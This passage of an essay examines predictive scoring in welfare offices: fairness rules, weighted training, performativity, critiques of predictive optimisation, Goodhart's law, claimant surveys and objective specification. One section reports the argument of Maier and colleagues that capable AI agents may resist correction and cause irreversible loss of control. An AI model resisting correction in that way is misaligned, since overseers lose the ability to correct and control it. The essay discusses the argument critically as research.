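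Zezulka and Genin also compared two approaches to allocating help. Flanders, in Belgium, gives priority to the people at highest risk. Austria planned to concentrate on people with middling prospects rather than those at highest risk, because it considered this more efficient. In the main simulation, the Austrian approach was no more efficient. Both approaches left 38.6% of people long-term unemployed, and the Austrian one had a slightly larger gender gap.

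These results assume that the records include everything that influenced both a caseworker's choice and the person's prospects, and that a programme works as well when it has more places. The second assumption is particularly doubtful for the fivefold expansion, since a course that only moves people ahead of other applicants would help less if everyone took it. With the original number of places, the policies differ by less than a percentage point, and the analysis does not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects. It makes a good case for forecasting outcomes, but does not show that fairness rules generally do harm.

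### Should values enter the training?

An office that considers a missed underpayment worse than an unnecessary check could give underpayments more weight in the loss during training. Or it could train the model to be accurate, then apply the weights when deciding which claims to check.

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on medical and everyday images. In its main example, a model looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and missing a case counted as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Training with the 99-to-1 weighting gave an average weighted loss of 0.805. Training without it and adjusting the predictions afterwards gave 0.749, about 7% lower, even though the weighted training was meant to minimise this loss. Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in all seven comparisons, although for one lung condition the gain was only 1.4%. The final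 classifications improved less, and in some cases not at all.

They explain the result by separating what a model learns from how it uses that knowledge. If q is the true chance of pneumonia, the prediction with the lowest weighted loss is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

This is 92% when q is 10%, and 99% when q is 50%. The two patients have very different chances of being ill, but weighted training does little to reward the model for telling them apart, because it should give a high prediction for both. Unweighted training rewards it for learning the difference. Someone still has to apply the weights later, because unadjusted predictions from unweighted training did worse than predictions from weighted training.

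*All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) supports tying training more closely to goals in systems that make a series of decisions. It shows that the most accurate model need not lead to the best decisions, because a less accurate one may do better if its errors don't affect the decision. But the paper also recommends ordinary data-fitting as a support, for example by fitting a model to data and then fine-tuning it towards the decision goal, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

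### Does the separation work when predictions change the data?

Autor and colleagues used fixed images, and an X-ray does not change when a model classifies it. They say their analysis does not cover dynamic and interactive settings, so applying their advice to a benefits office requires some care about what the model should learn.

*Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, by Genin and Zezulka, shows the difficulty with a hospital case. A model trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the forecasts to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have lost the treatment that kept them alive.

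Suppose the forecast risk of death is 5% for a patient with asthma and 11% for one without. Giving more weight to deaths lowers the hospital's risk threshold for admission, but it never puts the patient with asthma ahead of the other. Adjusting the predictions afterwards or using weighted training on the same records can't fix this. The hospital needs to know each patient's chance of dying with intensive care and without it.

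Values can therefore probably still be kept out of training if the model estimates the effects of each decision, as Kim and Perdomo propose, and people apply their values to those estimates. This doesn't work if the model only forecasts what will happen under existing practice. Nobody has repeated the X-ray comparison with data that the predictions affect, so it is unclear whether leaving values out of training would again give better results.

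Genin and Zezulka also defend the separation on democratic grounds. They object to steering caseworkers towards decisions that a designer prefers, partly because caseworkers who notice will react in ways that are hard to predict. They also point out that a model tuned to one policy is no basis for a fair comparison between that policy and another. If caseworkers instead see the likely result of each programme, people who want to help the worst-off first and those who care most about efficiency can argue from the same numbers.

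Values still influence those numbers, because somebody has to decide which options and results to include. If the office estimates payments but not the effort of completing the questionnaire, that effort will not come up in the argument. When each of several forecasts would come true if published, as can happen before a bank run, accuracy can't determine which one to publish.

### The case against predicting individuals

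Some critics would rather not use such systems at all. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about them on that basis. They argue that these systems share seven flaws that are hard to fix technically:

- A good prediction may lead to a bad decision.
- The model predicts something other than what people care about.
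- The training data do not match the setting where the model is used.
- Some futures are not very predictable.
- The system works less well for some groups.
- People have no effective way to challenge it.
- People change their behaviour in response to it.

One of their examples is a health programme that used medical costs to measure medical need, although people with poor access to care can be very ill and still have low costs. Another is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its maker claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a later study found 0.63. A third is a proposed kidney-transplant score based on how long a patient would live after the operation. It would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger were more likely to get a transplant.

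Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system should count as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws. In the published version, they argue that these systems fail on their own terms, because the flaws undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. For example, a proper appeals process takes staff time and so reduces the promised savings.

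Putting the burden of proof on the developer is reasonable for a benefits office, because claimants can't refuse to be scored and the office has the records needed to test the system. The evidence does not support a ban on all scoring. The researchers found 47 examples and studied eight particularly consequential ones, so their results don't show how common the flaws are. Human decisions can have many of the same flaws, as those of Amsterdam's caseworkers did. Two child-protection trials also found benefits from giving staff a score.

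The definition also excludes some systems. An error in a submitted claim already exists, so a model that looks for it is not strictly predicting the future. Better data could therefore make such a model more accurate than one that predicts whether a child will finish school. But the model can still have the other flaws. The researchers introduced their paper on the website Normal Tech, where they offer 27 questions that campaigners can use to challenge a system and developers can use to check their own.

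### Limits on the operator and collective action

Limits on an operator's power don't depend on finding the right objective. A law could forbid the office from stopping payments unless a person makes the decision, or from using its scores for anything except offering help. Such limits matter more for a public office than for most firms, because claimants can't move to a competitor.

Claimants can also act together. Suppose the form has a box for people who prefer letters by post. 200 people tick it, all with irregular earnings, and 40 of their claims contain errors. A claimants' association then asks 600 people with correct claims to tick it too. If they all do and the office checks all 800 claims, it will find errors in 5% of them instead of 20%, and a retrained model may give a lower score to anyone who ticks the box. The 600 are only 3% of claimants, but they have a large effect because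 few other people use the box. Hardt and other researchers modelled this kind of collective action in 2023, with members of a group agreeing on how to change their own data.

Unlike an individual who games a score, a group can change what the model learns. This could give claimants some bargaining power over an office that ignores them. But if the office rarely checks the group's claims, it will learn little from them. It can also stop using the box once it notices what the group is doing. The tactic also lowers the scores of people whose claims do contain errors, and it does not replace a formal say in how the system works.

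### Will any fixed objective fail?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no written objective can safely be optimised without limit. Let G be how well a system serves its developers' real goal, M its score on the objective they can measure, and ξ = M − G the error. If ξ has a heavier tail than G, meaning that extreme values are more common for ξ than for G, then a very high M is more likely to come from a large error than from a very good system.

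Suppose the office has 1,000 possible letters, each with a real quality between 0 and 10. For 999 of them, the measured score equals the real quality. The remaining letter frightens people into withdrawing their claims, so recorded errors almost disappear, and it scores 50 although its real quality is 0. If the office tries five letters at random and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a 0.5% chance of choosing the frightening letter, but if it tries all 1,000, it is certain to choose it.

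The argument needs several premises:

- The written objective leaves out part of the goal, or training satisfies it imperfectly.
- The resulting errors are more extreme than the real differences in quality.
- The search is strong enough to find those errors.
- Nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will begin to do harm.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it implies only that there will be a gap between the objective and the goal, not that the gap will become disastrous. The second premise is the main point of disagreement. Maier and colleagues rely on mathematical results for particular families of distributions, and argue that heavy-tailed errors are a plausible default for general-purpose AI because human preferences are complex. They acknowledge that nobody can measure the error's distribution when the real goal can't be written down.

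An office choosing between three ways of contacting people searches far fewer options than a system that writes a different message for every claimant. The office can also stop if random checks or surveys reveal harm, even if it couldn't have predicted when the harm would begin. Maier and colleagues want a fixed limit on optimisation because they expect capable AI agents to resist correction and cause irreversible loss of control. Their reasoning depends on assumptions about agents that don't hold for a model that only ranks claims. They leave performativity out of their main argument because they consider the research on it too preliminary, though they expect performativity to add another source of error.

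### Who should decide?

Surveys can help an office choose how much weight to give to speed, mistakes and effort, but the average answer may hide the views of the people most affected. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two of three studies, people chose between a slower decision by a public servant and a faster one by an AI system that wrongly rejected more claims. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

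On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and Britons 5. But people receiving benefits were less willing to use the AI, by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits, so their answers lowered the average by only about 1.2 points. An office that followed the average would therefore be closer to the views of people who don't claim benefits than to the views of those who do.

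Some participants guessed how the other group would answer. People who did not claim benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 in Britain, where accurate guesses earned money. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance, but American claimants clearly underestimated non-claimants' willingness, by 4.8 points.

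Telling British participants that a claimant could appeal to a human had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. The Max Planck Society's press release about the research, *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), says that a right of appeal slightly increased trust, but the paper's result is too uncertain to support this. A right of appeal may still be worth having because it can correct mistakes.

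The gaps between the groups are modest and the choices were hypothetical. Current claimants would not include people who had already given up claiming, whose views also matter. Dong and colleagues therefore provide a good reason to ask claimants directly, but they don't show how to weigh the answers against the interests of taxpayers.

It would be sensible for analysts to estimate the results of each option, and for elected officials to choose the weights in public and answer for them. Claimants should help decide which results to measure and which burdens are unacceptable before the office builds anything. Consultation alone may change little. Amsterdam's Participation Council called for an end to Smart Check in 2022, but the city still ran its live pilot the following year.

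### What to write down besides the target

"Reduce wrong payments" leaves the office free to do so by helping people or by frightening them away. A fuller specification would say how the system may reach its target and what the office expects to happen. For the phone calls, it might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Fewer wrong payments, counting entitled people who get nothing |
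| Permitted routes of influence | Explaining questions and correcting forms, but not discouraging claims |
| Expected response | Errors among people with irregular earnings fall from 20% to 12%, and no more of them stop claiming |
| Who bears the costs | The office pays for the calls, and each claimant spends no more than 20 minutes |
| What counts as failure | An error rate still above 16% after a year, or a rise in the number of entitled people who do not claim |
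| When to stop | At once if calls lead to wrongful loss of benefits, and after a year if the policy has failed |

The scoring, as well as the written policy, needs to reflect which ways of achieving a result are permitted. If a caseworker earns a bonus for reducing errors, and a withdrawn claim counts as one error fewer, the caseworker has a reason to discourage claims even if the written policy forbids it. Path-specific objectives apply this principle in training by giving no credit for results achieved through forbidden changes.

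Writing down the expected response makes a surprise easier to recognise. If errors fall to 12% as expected but 500 more people stop claiming, the office has missed its target, because wrong payments plus entitled people who get nothing rise from 1,120 to 1,240. An office that had written down only the expected error rate would have counted the calls as a success. The office should also forecast how people who learn the rule later will respond, and state when it will measure their response.

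The office needs to measure the burden on different groups separately, because an average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Twenty minutes on the phone may be easy for one claimant and very difficult for another who is deaf or speaks little English. The office could offer those claimants a different kind of help and count its cost too.

The office has to choose a failure threshold it can detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 12% from one of 20%, it would need about 330 independent random checks of people who got a call and about 330 of similar people who did not. Detecting a rate just above 16% would take far more checks, so the office should state how it will treat an uncertain result. It could end the calls unless the evidence shows a worthwhile improvement, or continue them for a fixed period while it collects more data.

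Officials who have spent money on a system and promised savings have a reason to reinterpret a bad result. The office should therefore set the stopping rule before launch and give someone outside the project the power to enforce it. It should also keep enough trained staff and working procedures to process claims without the system, or it may be unable to shut the system down when the rule requires it.
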